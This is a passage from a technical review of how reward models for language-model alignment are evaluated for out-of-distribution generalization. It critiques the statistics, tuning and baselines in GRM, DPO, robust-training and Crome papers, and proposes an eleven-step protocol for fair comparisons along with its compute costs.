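(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text, where L_text = −log σ(β log π(y_c|x)).

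L_reward is the ordinary preference loss, and π(y_c|x) is the probability the text layer assigns to the chosen answer. L_text rises as that answer becomes less likely. Yang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and the weight α to 0.01. They also tried two text losses based on DPO, but found this one the most stable.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench supplies the human judgements described earlier.

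| Model | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Plain baseline | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Label smoothing | 71.5% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Average of three plain models | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

GRM gained 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment and 2.2 on MT-Bench, the two outside datasets, but only 1.1 on familiar data. A method that improves generalization would be expected to gain more on outside data. However, the average of three plain models scored 0.3 points higher than GRM on MT-Bench, although it takes three times as many training runs. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that GRM consistently outperforms the baselines on both outside datasets.

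The first row is a version of the frozen-feature test, which few papers include. Ordinary fine-tuning added 8.3 points on familiar data but only 1.7 on MT-Bench, so most of the baseline's accuracy on MT-Bench came from features Gemma already had. With only 8,000 training pairs, fine-tuning lowered the HHH-Alignment score from the frozen model's 68.8% to 65.1%, while GRM scored 71.9%. This supports the explanation that preference training can damage useful features and that the text loss protects them.

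In the main comparison, GRM also differs from the baselines in its scoring layer, which is a small nonlinear network instead of a linear one. When Yang and colleagues removed the text loss by setting α to zero, GRM's OOD accuracy fell. If that test kept the nonlinear layer, the layer alone does not explain the gain.

### How uncertain the gain is

The GRM tables have no error bars, and the paper does not give the size of HHH-Alignment. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) tested reward models on the same dataset. Each accuracy it reports for these models corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 216, so the test probably had about that many. On a test of that size, a gain of 6.4 points is about 14 pairs.

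If we treat the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of their difference is

√[(0.734 × 0.266 + 0.798 × 0.202) / 216] = 4.1 points.

The gain is 1.6 times its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 14.4 points. The gain would be significant at the 5% level in a paired test if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 23% of the pairs, which is plausible. Yang and colleagues average the scores of four subsets, so the true standard error may be slightly larger.

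The statistical significance of GRM's 2.2-point gain over the baseline on MT-Bench depends on how strongly judgements of the same question are correlated. If the two models disagree on 20% of the 3,355 judgements and the judgements are independent, the gain is 2.9 times its standard error. A correlation of only 0.1 within each question would reduce that to 1.3 times.

These calculations leave out training noise. Yang and colleagues trained three plain models with different random seeds for the ensemble, but they didn't report how much the baseline varies between seeds. They partly make up for this by repeating the comparison with different amounts of data. On HHH-Alignment, GRM's gain was 6.8 points with 8,000 pairs, 8.4 with 40,000 and 6.4 with 400,000. On MT-Bench, it was 2.1, 3.9 and 2.2. A lucky training run is unlikely to recur three times, so the gain probably reflects the method. But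 all three comparisons use the same test items, so they add little evidence about how large the gain would be on other items.

### Whether α was tuned on the test data

Yang and colleagues call α the most impactful hyperparameter. They plot accuracy against α on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, the two test sets in their main table, and describe no other data for choosing it. If they used the plot to set the default of 0.01, this would be oracle selection, meaning they tuned α on the test data. They chose the number of epochs properly, using the loss on a held-out 1% of the training data.

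Yang and colleagues gave the baselines less attention. They fixed the strength of label smoothing, which penalizes overconfidence, at 0.1. They gave GRM's linear variant its own α of 0.001 because, they report, a smaller value was better, but they don't say on which data.

Another experiment in the paper suggests how much this matters. Yang and colleagues replaced L_text with −log π(y_c|x), the usual loss for training a language model. For an answer of ordinary length, log π is negative enough that L_text nearly equals −β log π. Since β is 0.1, an α of 0.001 with the usual loss should have about the same effect as an α of 0.01 with L_text, and the results are consistent with this.

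| Weight on the usual loss | ID, 400,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 pairs | ID, 40,000 pairs | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73.3% | 80.2% | 70.8% | 80.7% |
| 0.005 | 72.8% | 77.6% | 69.7% | 72.4% |

With 40,000 pairs, the worse setting scores 8.3 points lower on HHH-Alignment than the better one and only 2.1 above the plain baseline, so a user who chose badly would lose most of the benefit. However, the setting with the higher OOD accuracy also has the higher ID accuracy at both data sizes, so ID validation would have chosen it too. Lucky selection would also explain only part of the gain. If Yang and colleagues had tried five equally good values of α and the errors had a correlation of 0.8, picking the best on HHH-Alignment would have added about 1.5 points.

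Using the test sets to choose α was therefore a flaw in the procedure, but it probably didn't cause the result. The default α also stayed the same for both base models and all amounts of data, which left little room to fit it to any one test.

### Less data and more optimization

GRM's largest gain in accuracy came with less data and a larger base model. Its linear variant raised the RewardBench average from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 pairs and Mistral 7B. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, so the choice of prompts adds only one or two points of noise to the difference.

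More than half of this gain comes from the reasoning section, where accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.5%. Label smoothing alone reached 79.7% there, so much of the improvement is not specific to GRM. The reasoning section also contains the mathematics items with the accidental format cue that Wu and colleagues found, so a method can gain or lose many points by changing how the model responds to that cue. GRM's advantage over label smoothing is clearer on safety, where GRM scored 81.5% and label smoothing scored 67.5%.

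The paper also reports that an eight-billion-parameter version scored 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model with the same base model and training data. Liu and colleagues found matches for 800 RewardBench prompts in that training set, Preference 700K. The overlap doesn't clearly favour either model, but it makes RewardBench a poor test of their performance on unseen data.

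Yang and colleagues went further than most by testing what happens when a policy optimizes against a reward model's scores. They had a gold reward model label 20,000 pairs, trained GRM and several baselines on them, and used each for best-of-n sampling and PPO. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, the gold score rose by 1.5 with the 7B version of GRM and by 0.5 with the plain baseline. Under PPO, the baselines' gold scores soon fell while GRM's kept rising. GRM also still performed well when they flipped a quarter of the training labels.

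The gold model was trained on all of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the training pairs and the test prompts. The experiment therefore tests the shift in responses that optimization causes, but not a change in the prompts or in the standard for judging responses. Yang and colleagues also ran PPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This makes overoptimization easier to see, but may exaggerate the benefit for developers who use one.

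In a separate check, GPT-4o judged responses to 100 prompts. The policy trained with GRM beat the one trained with the plain 2B reward model on 68 prompts, lost on 27 and tied on 5. With 7B reward models, it won 73 and lost 21. Equally good policies would be very unlikely to produce results this lopsided, although each result came from a single training run. These results are better evidence for GRM than the HHH-Alignment score in the main table.

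### A stronger baseline with the same settings

Mandal and colleagues trained their own plain baseline with the same base model, the same collection and the hyperparameters that Yang and colleagues had published. They did no further tuning.

| Model (Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs) | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline, Yang and colleagues | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
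| GRM, Yang and colleagues | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% | 70.8% |
| Plain baseline, Mandal and colleagues | 76.5% | 83.3% | 72.7% | 72.3% |

The second baseline is more accurate than the first on every test, and more accurate than GRM on all but MT-Bench. It also beats GRM's linear variant on RewardBench, where that variant scores 71.5%. The 4.4-point gap between the two baselines on familiar data is too large to be due to chance in which pairs were selected for the test, since it has about 8,000 of them.

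Neither paper explains the difference. Yang and colleagues trained with batches of 16 pairs. Mandal and colleagues list 16 pairs per device on a machine with eight GPUs, so each of their updates may have used 128. The two groups may also have drawn different samples from Unified-Feedback. On HHH-Alignment, part of the gap could come from scoring, because Yang and colleagues average the scores from four subsets, while the other scores appear to be percentages of all pairs.

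Small details of training changed the plain baseline's scores by more than GRM did on three of the four tests. GRM might have improved just as much under the new conditions, so these results don't refute it. But its advantage might also shrink, since the methods tested in the ERM++ study of image classifiers added much less to a strong baseline than to a weak one. Finding out would require training GRM in the newer setup.

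Mandal and colleagues also show how much the baseline varies between runs. They trained it twice on Unified-Feedback without the HH-RLHF portion, apparently with identical settings. The two models scored 75.8% and 73.6% on MT-Bench, a difference as large as GRM's gain on that test.

Anthropic produced both HH-RLHF and HHH-Alignment. After HH-RLHF was removed from the training data, accuracy on HHH-Alignment fell from 83.3% to 78.2% in one run and 79.6% in the other. This drop of 8 to 11 pairs could be chance, but it is in the direction expected if the datasets share a standard of judgement. Removing the Chatbot Arena conversations, which LMSYS released alongside the MT-Bench judgements, did not reduce accuracy on MT-Bench. Removing training data that shares a source with a test set is a useful check on how far the test set is OOD, and Yang and colleagues did not report one.

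### DPO's implicit reward under a fairer comparison

Lin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models and DPO's implicit reward models on the same preference pairs from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, using three language models and three seeds. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own source and on five other datasets.

Hyperparameters were chosen on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so no OOD labels influenced the choice. The search covered nine configurations for the ordinary reward model and 27 for DPO, which has an extra setting, β. DPO did worse despite the larger search, so unequal tuning cannot easily explain the result.

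Selecting settings by in-distribution accuracy may still have put DPO at a disadvantage. Its two best configurations with Gemma 7B had nearly the same validation accuracy, 80.5% with a β of 0.03 and 80.4% with a β of 0.1. Lin and colleagues used the first configuration throughout, but a higher β keeps the trained model closer to its starting point, which could help on unfamiliar data. They also reused the settings for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, although Chatbot Arena has only about 22,000 pairs and may need different ones.

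Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training source, the implicit reward was 0.1 points more accurate on familiar data and 2.8 points less accurate on unfamiliar data, where it was behind in all nine. The combinations share language models and test sets, so they are not nine independent results. A more cautious analysis averages the gap on unfamiliar data within each training source, which gives 2.0 points for Chatbot Arena, 3.8 for HH-RLHF and 2.6 for UltraFeedback. Treating these as a sample of three gives a 95% interval for the mean gap of 0.5 to 5.0 points. The gap is small, but its interval excludes zero, which may not be true of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment.

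The OOD tests differ in how unfamiliar they are. Nectar takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, yet Lin and colleagues cite training on HH-RLHF and testing on Nectar as a heavy shift in both prompts and answers. This test has the largest gap in their detailed results for Gemma 2B, at 5.0 points. Without Nectar, the average gap keeps the same direction but falls from 2.4 to 1.8 points after training on HH-RLHF, and from 3.1 to 2.8 after training on UltraFeedback.

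The detailed results also imply a smaller effect for Gemma 2B than the paper's summary table reports, with an average gap of 2.1 points across the three training sources instead of 3.7. The detailed results have no standard deviations, so they may come from a single seed. The ordinary reward model is ahead in 11 of their 15 OOD tests.

Lin and colleagues also tested the shifts separately. For response shift, they generated new answers to UltraFeedback prompts with two versions of Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 labelled the pairs using UltraFeedback's original protocol, which kept the standard roughly constant. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles labelled by the same annotators. The implicit reward did worse in both cases, so the main result does not depend entirely on unexplained differences between datasets.

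Results on RewardBench were less consistent. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward averaged higher, 60.1% to 56.3%, but after training on the other two sources it trailed by 5.7 and 6.9 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that the chat items in RewardBench may explain the reversal. But the implicit reward led by 11.6 points in reasoning and only 6.2 in easy chat, so chat explains less of the reversal than reasoning does. The reversal may also be partly noise. The implicit reward's percentages in the four sections match whole numbers of items out of 96, 128, 192 and 368, which suggests it was tested on far fewer items than the full benchmark contains. With so few items, the standard error of its average alone would be about 1.6 points.

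Lin and colleagues also tested the two reward models in use. They trained Gemma 2B on its own answers for two rounds of DPO, with one of the reward models choosing the preferred answers. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, Gemma won 10.1% of comparisons before these rounds, 13.9% after training with the ordinary reward model, and 11.1% after training with the implicit one. The result agrees with the accuracy tests, but it comes from one base model and has no error bars.

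*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) later refined the finding by separating token-level shift, in which the wording changes, from domain shift, in which the subject changes. In an experiment with mathematical problems, ordinary and implicit reward models both reached 97% accuracy on familiar data. Under token-level shift, the ordinary model reached 99% and the implicit one 52%, about the same as guessing. Under domain shift, both were close to 50%. The paper also tested and rejected two other explanations for the gap, one of which was that the implicit reward's formula subtracts the starting model's log-probabilities. Its results support the conclusion that implicit rewards generalize worse, but only under some shifts, which an average over mixed datasets cannot show.

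### What four papers report

*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) lists GRM's approach, ensembles, data augmentation and direct correction of known biases as the main ways to improve generalization. Work on data augmentation is especially active. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which uses a language model to list five qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy. The language model then rewrites answers to improve or degrade one quality at a time, which creates new preference pairs. Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, so the reward model learns to ignore style when neither answer is relevant.

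The table compares this paper with the three discussed above. All four were chosen because they train their own reward models, name their training data, claim a difference in OOD accuracy and describe their experiments in detail. They can illustrate recent practice but cannot show how common a habit is. "Not stated" means only that a paper does not report a check, which may still have been run.

| | Yang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Mandal and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
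|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift named | New prompts and answers, not separated | Prompt, response and mixed shifts | Prompt shift, but tests mix several | Misleading cues, on two related benchmarks |
| Check for overlap with test data | Not stated | Not stated | Retrained without each of two sources | Not stated in the experimental setup |
| Data for choosing settings | Held-out training pairs for epochs; only test sets shown for α | Held-out training pairs | Only test sets shown for the main setting | Variants compared on test sets |
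| Tuning of baselines | One setting each | 9 configurations, against 27 for DPO | None; settings from the GRM paper | None; settings from an earlier method |
| Training runs | No repeats reported | 3 | 5 for the main RewardBench result, 1 for most other reward-model tests | 3 for one base model, 1 for the other two |
| Error bars | None | Standard deviation over runs | Standard error over runs | Standard deviation over runs |
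| Interval or paired test for the gain | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated in the experimental setup |
| Optimization test | Best-of-n and PPO | Repeated DPO | PPO and DPO, scored on existing answers | Best-of-n, up to 32 answers |

Three of the four repeat at least some of their training runs, and all four examine what happens when a policy uses or optimizes the reward. But none tests the gain itself on paired items, and only one looks for an effect of related training data. A newer paper shows how easily training, selection and test data can become linked. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* tests on RewardBench after training on 70,000 pairs from Preference 700K, the collection with 800 matching prompts. Its method depends on a separately trained network, whose checkpoint seems to have been chosen by accuracy on 300 pairs, 200 of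 them from RewardBench 2.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) measures robustness by the percentage drop in accuracy when the test answers are altered, which is hard to interpret without the accuracies themselves. Regardless of that measure, the method has the practical advantage of adding only about 4,300 training examples to a set of 42,500, while RRM, an older augmentation method, expands the same set to 340,000.

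### Baselines with less training or less help

Crome's results look strong. For reward models built on Gemma 2 9B that compare two answers directly, the RewardBench average was 81.2% for the plain baseline, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for Crome. On reWordBench, which rewrites the same items, the scores were 60.0%, 64.7% and 72.7%. Crome's accuracy on familiar data was 74.0%, slightly lower than the other two. Over three runs, the standard deviations on RewardBench were 0.6 points or less, so training noise does not explain the gain there.

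The plain baseline was trained much less than Crome. All three models trained for one epoch with the same learning rate and batches of 256 pairs, but the baseline had about 60,000 pairs, or about 230 updates, while Crome had about 3.5 times as many pairs, or about 820 updates. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the plain pairwise model scored only 53.8% on RewardBench and was below 50% on safety and reasoning, so it may simply have been undertrained. Crome's 17-point lead over it is therefore weak evidence of generalization. The comparison with RRM, which Crome beats by 4.5 points, is fairer because RRM expands the data by a similar factor.

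Unlike RRM, Crome also uses a stronger language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to identify the qualities and write the new answers. When Srivastava and colleagues used a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, instead, Crome's lead over RRM with the 9B reward model fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They take the remaining lead as a sign that Crome's strength lies in its causal method. That may be true of the lead that remains, but the rest depended on the stronger language model. A team without access to such a model should expect the smaller gain.

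Srivastava and colleagues also used the test data to choose a variant. They compared five versions of the augmentation on RewardBench and reWordBench. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, and another version did best on reWordBench. They published all the comparisons, which show that every version with tied pairs beat the one without them. The results therefore support adding tied pairs more strongly than they support choosing one version over another.

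### One run compared with five

The paper by Mandal and colleagues shows most clearly what repeated runs can reveal. Their method gives more weight to hard training pairs. In an ordinary batch of 16, each pair has a weight of 0.0625. The robust version can move a share ρ of the total weight from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. With ρ = 0.2, the three easiest pairs lose all their weight, the fourth loses a fifth of it, and the hardest pair's weight rises to 0.26. This is meant to prepare the model for data in which hard cases are more common. But a pair can be hard because its label is wrong, so the method may amplify labelling errors.

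A detailed table from a single run makes the method look effective. The RewardBench average rose from 71.7% for the plain baseline to 74.6% with ρ = 0.4. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose from 47.7% to 71.1%, a gain of 23.4 points that Mandal and colleagues quote in the text. They also quote gains on three other reasoning subsets, but each of these uses the ρ that did best on that subset.

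Their main table, which averages five runs, shows something quite different.

| Model (Gemma 2B) | RewardBench average, five runs | Reasoning, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline | 72.3% ± 0.4% | 66.8% ± 1.8% |
| ρ = 0.1 | 72.7% ± 0.1% | 68.9% ± 0.3% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 72.9% ± 0.5% | 71.4% ± 1.6% |
| ρ = 0.4 | 61.0% ± 4.0% | 52.1% ± 7.3% |

The setting that did best in the single run averaged 11 points below the baseline. The best setting over five runs, ρ = 0.2, beat the baseline by 0.6 points, about the standard error of the difference. With Mistral 7B, the same setting scored 78.8% and the baseline 79.3%. These results give little support to the paper's claim that robust training improves average reward-model accuracy, though a moderate gain in reasoning is still possible.

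The standard error of 1.8 points on reasoning also implies that the plain baseline's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about four points. Large single-run gains in this section, including the reversal that Lin and colleagues found, could therefore be partly due to variation between runs.

### Limits of the optimization tests

An optimization test is informative only if it measures the quality of the answers the policy generates. Mandal and colleagues trained policies with PPO and DPO, but scored them by whether they assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in an existing pair than to the rejected one. A policy can pass this test and still write poor answers, because the test includes none of the text it generates. The experiment compares implicit preferences before and after optimization and cannot detect overoptimization.

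Srivastava and colleagues tested reward models on new answers, though they reused the prompts from the accuracy test. They generated up to 32 answers to each RewardBench prompt, used each reward model to select one, and had GPT-4 compare the selected answers. With 32 answers per prompt, the answer selected with Crome won 45% of comparisons against the one selected with RRM and lost 22%.

Their safety test shows a limit that the accuracy scores do not. It measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts for which the selected answer complies.

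| Answers per prompt | Plain baseline | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome's advantage grows with the number of answers, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasize, but the selected answers also became less safe under all three reward models as the number grew. Crome only slowed this decline, even though its score on RewardBench's safety section was 12 points above RRM's. A move from 2 to 32 answers is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 2.5, and the paper does not test reinforcement learning, which could optimize more strongly.

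### Poor reporting and false results

The GRM paper lacks error bars, a reporting gap that Yang and colleagues could largely fill by publishing item-by-item results and the scores of the three plain models they already trained. The gain is credible because it recurs across different amounts of data, base models and judges, but its size over a stronger baseline is unknown.

Training a baseline for too few updates is a flaw in the experiment that better reporting cannot fix. Srivastava and colleagues would have to train the plain model for longer. Until someone does, their results are stronger evidence of a gain over RRM than of a gain over ordinary training.

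The evidence against a claim can also come from the paper that makes it. Mandal and colleagues report five runs, every value of ρ, a second base model and retraining without related data. Readers can tell from these results, but not from the single-run table, that the average gain is close to zero and that the best setting usually fails. The table alone would have made the method look more successful.

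## What a fair comparison would require

When a new method scores higher than the plain baseline, the researcher has to rule out every explanation other than a better method. The protocol proposed below puts the safeguards discussed so far in the order a researcher would apply them. It borrows rules from DomainBed and from AlgoPerf, a benchmark for algorithms that train neural networks. None of the four papers compared above follows every step, and exploratory work does not need to.

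| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Choosing the claim after seeing which result looks best |
| 2. Name the shift by its factors | Crediting a method with handling a shift that the test did not contain |
| 3. Fix the base model and preference data | Mistaking better starting weights or data for a better method |
| 4. Check for overlap | Mistaking memory for generalization |
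| 5. Fix the selection rule and search space | Tuning on the test labels, directly or through earlier experiments |
| 6. Give every method the same budget | Beating a baseline that nobody tuned |
| 7. Add a frozen-feature baseline and an ensemble | Crediting the method with what the base model knew or what extra compute could buy |
| 8. Repeat the whole search | Reporting a lucky configuration or training run |
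| 9. Open the final test once | Picking the best of several test results |
| 10. Report each shift with a paired interval | Hiding a failure in an average, or reporting noise as a gain |
| 11. Add an optimization test if the claim concerns training | Assuming that accuracy on fixed answers carries over to a trained policy |

### Before training starts

A testable claim specifies the method, the baseline, the measure, the shifts and the smallest gain worth having. For example, a researcher might claim that with a two-billion-parameter base model and 100,000 training pairs, method A beats the plain baseline by at least one point of pairwise accuracy on each of three named shifts. Publishing the claim before training makes it harder to drop an inconvenient shift later. The claim also determines how many test pairs the researcher has to collect.

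For each test, the researcher then records whether the prompts, the answers or the judges differ from those in the training data. A controlled shift often needs no new data. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a testbed for models that predict trajectories, creates shifts by re-dividing existing scenarios. One function describes each scenario, and another uses the description to decide which scenarios to withhold for the test. For preference pairs, the first function could compute how much longer the preferred answer is than the rejected one, and the second could withhold most pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. The format and the annotators would stay the same, although the withheld pairs may also differ from the training pairs in subject or difficulty.

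*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) provides three ready-made shifts: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. These descriptions name only the subjects, so a researcher still has to work out which factors change. The engineering and cooking labels come from different Reddit communities, so that shift may change the standard of judgement as well as the prompts.

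Every method should start from the same base model and the same preference pairs. If a method uses an outside language model to write extra pairs, as Crome does, the baseline should also get extra pairs from the same outside model, written without the method's special instructions. A general claim about a method requires testing it on a second base model with different pretraining.

Researchers should check whether the training and test data share prompts, answers or annotators before they start training. If they find overlap afterwards, they have to decide which test pairs to remove when they already know which method would benefit.

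Validation on in-distribution data is a sensible default for choosing settings, but a method that gives up in-distribution accuracy for robustness needs leave-one-source-out validation or a separate out-of-distribution development set. Whoever proposes the method should specify how to choose its settings, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend.

The researcher should fix the number of trials before choosing the ranges to search. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, found that successful training algorithms need search spaces tailored to the tuning budget. A wide range of learning rates may be reasonable with 100 trials, but with only five, most trials could land on useless values. AlgoPerf also requires a single search space for all its tasks, which prevents entrants from adjusting the ranges for each task. A reward-model comparison could likewise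 use the same ranges for every training source.

### Equal tuning and stronger baselines

Research on optimizers, the algorithms that update a network's weights, shows how much an untuned baseline can distort a comparison. Many papers claim that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that tuning only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made it up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. When they tuned eleven optimizers separately, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

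Different methods can need different settings, so a fair comparison tunes each one equally instead of giving them all the same settings. In one comparison of optimizers, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. The plain reward model therefore needs its own search over learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.

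A fair budget counts compute as well as configurations. If one run of the new method takes twice as long as a plain run, the baseline should get twice as many trials. The time spent generating extra training data counts too. In one AlgoPerf track, any time an entry spends trying configurations counts towards its result. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 entries from the latest round, each of which had to use one configuration for nine different tasks. The runner-up was nominally a newer optimizer, but its settings made it equivalent to a well-tuned AdamW.

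The frozen-feature baseline needs tuning as well. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained linear layers on the frozen features of models that handle text and images. Features from before the last layer gave better results than last-layer features at every model size. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning matched this stronger baseline only at eight billion parameters and above. On another, it was still behind at 32 billion, although that run had stopped at step 150 of 400. Tuning the baseline should therefore include choosing which layer supplies the features.

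The researcher should freeze the base model before training it on the preference pairs. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model on preferences and then freezes it, which gave higher accuracy than freezing the original model at both sizes tested. The result is a better reward model but an unsuitable baseline, because its features already reflect the fine-tuning.

Freezing reward models after training can still help explain a gain. Le and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3 with different methods, froze them, and fitted the same kind of linear layer to each. Features from their own method gave higher accuracy than those from ordinary weak-to-strong training, by 4.9 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 0.9 points on UltraFeedback. This fits their explanation that the method preserves useful features of the base model.

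Averaging several plain models is a simple way to turn extra compute into robustness. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that optimizing against an ensemble almost always worked better than optimizing against a single reward model. Its reward models were tiny by current standards, but GRM also failed to beat a three-model average on MT-Bench. A method that takes three times the compute of plain training should therefore have to beat an average of three plain models. The researcher should rescale the three models' scores to a common spread before averaging them, or the model with the largest score gaps will dominate the average.

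If the new method takes no more compute than plain training, the researcher can train one model with several scoring layers instead of several separate models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a model with three such layers performed about as well under PPO as three separate models.

A random search can succeed by luck, so the researcher should repeat it with new configurations, initial weights, data order and data split. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first AlgoPerf competition did this. Each entry in the main track had five trials to reach a target on each task, and the organizers repeated this search five times. On one image-classification task, three entries reached the target in at least one of the five searches but missed it in most, so a single search could have made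 any of them look successful.

### The final test

Only the chosen models enter the final test. With four methods and three repeats, that means 12 models, however many the researcher trained. Ideally, someone outside the project keeps the test labels until the researcher has submitted the scores. If a bug forces a second attempt, the paper should report both results.

For each shift, the researcher computes the gain over the baseline in each repeat, then reports the average gain with an interval that accounts for both the variation between repeats and the paired, clustered error over test pairs. The paper should also publish the results for each item so that others can check the interval or combine the data with their own.

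*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* simulated how often different rules for comparing methods err. Comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of real improvements and accepted about 10% of false ones. A better rule accepted the new method only if its win rate over 50 paired runs was significantly above one half and plausibly above three quarters. This rule missed about 30% of real improvements and accepted about 5% of false ones. Few researchers can run each method 50 times, but the error rates for single runs are a strong argument for running each method more than once.

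A claim about training policies should be tested by optimizing policies against the reward model, because accuracy is necessary for good results in RLHF but, as Malik and colleagues conclude, does not guarantee them. The new method, the plain baseline and the ensemble should each be used to train the same starting policy on the same prompts.

Someone should also read the resulting answers, because an automatic judge may share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues manually identified five changes that made their trained policies' answers very different from both the starting policy's answers and those in the preference data. In one task, after training against an ensemble, the character sequences that summaries shared with their source documents were twice as long as before.

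### How much of the protocol a claim needs

Researchers can skip most of the demanding steps for an exploratory result. They pick one base model and one named shift, try five configurations each of the plain baseline and the new method, choose the best of each by ID validation, and train each chosen configuration twice more. This means training 14 models, plus a frozen-feature baseline. It supports the claim that the method beat a tuned baseline on that shift with that base model. The study should still include the overlap check, the equal budget and the unopened test set, because they add little work and a failure in any of them could reverse the result.

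To claim that method A generalizes better, a paper must complete every step that applies and test two base models on several independent shifts. At least one test should isolate a shift in prompts, at least one should isolate a shift in responses, and at least one should use a new source in which several factors change together. The conclusion should still name the shifts tested, because success on three or four is limited evidence about others.

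Finished models with secret training data need a different kind of comparison, because outsiders cannot equalize the data or the tuning budgets, or tell which test data are out of distribution. Outsiders can still compare the models on fresh data if they collect prompts after the newest model's release, obtain new answers, have judges with no connection to the competing models label the answers, and keep everything private until they have scored every model. The result supports a ranking on that kind of data at that time, but it does not show which training method is better or which model generalizes better.

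Even such a ranking depends heavily on how the test selects its items. On Zhou and Li's RMGAP benchmark, which varies the style a prompt asks for, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has an accuracy of 68.0% and the older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has 64.7%. In the PMDC competition from *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, the older model leads, with 44.1% agreement to the newer model's 24.9%. The main ranking should therefore come from a random sample of fresh pairs, while the pairs on which models disagree most can help explain it. Searching for disagreements also requires many more judgements as models are added, because every pair of models needs its own cases. PMDC would need 450 judgements for ten models and 1,900 for 20.

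Controlled alterations can add detail about finished models. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tests whether each of ten kinds of alteration, five to prompts and five to answers, has a significant effect on a reward model. All ten did for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared with six for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. A significant effect may still be small, so the count alone does not measure robustness.

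### What the full version costs

Suppose a researcher compares the plain baseline, a new method and two published rivals. With three searches per method and 20 configurations per search, the researcher must train 4 × 3 × 20 = 240 models. Lin and colleagues report that training a two-billion-parameter reward model on about 100,000 pairs takes about 12 hours on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. All 240 models would therefore take about 2,880 A100-hours, or 15 days on a machine with eight A100s. At an assumed price of $2 per A100-hour, this would cost $5,760. Seven-billion-parameter models take 36 hours each, which raises the total to 8,640 A100-hours. Adding a second base model of the same size would double either total.

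Leave-one-source-out validation over five sources takes five runs per configuration, which raises the 2,880 hours to 14,400. Retraining the 12 chosen configurations on all the data adds 144 hours. The total would be somewhat lower, because each validation run uses only four of the five sources.

The extra baselines add little compute. The ensemble can average the three best plain models from each search, which are already trained. The frozen-feature baseline needs one pass through the training data without updating the weights, which takes roughly a third of the compute of a training run, or about four hours. The researcher can save the features from that pass and reuse them for every configuration.

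The table shows the cost of several designs for four methods with two billion parameters. The last column gives the chance that one random search of n trials includes at least one of the best 10% of configurations, which is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Design | Training runs | A100-hours | Chance of trying a top-10% configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 configurations, 3 searches, leave-one-source-out validation | 1,212 | 14,544 | 88% |
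| The same, but only for the best 5 configurations by ID validation | 552 | 6,624 | 88% |
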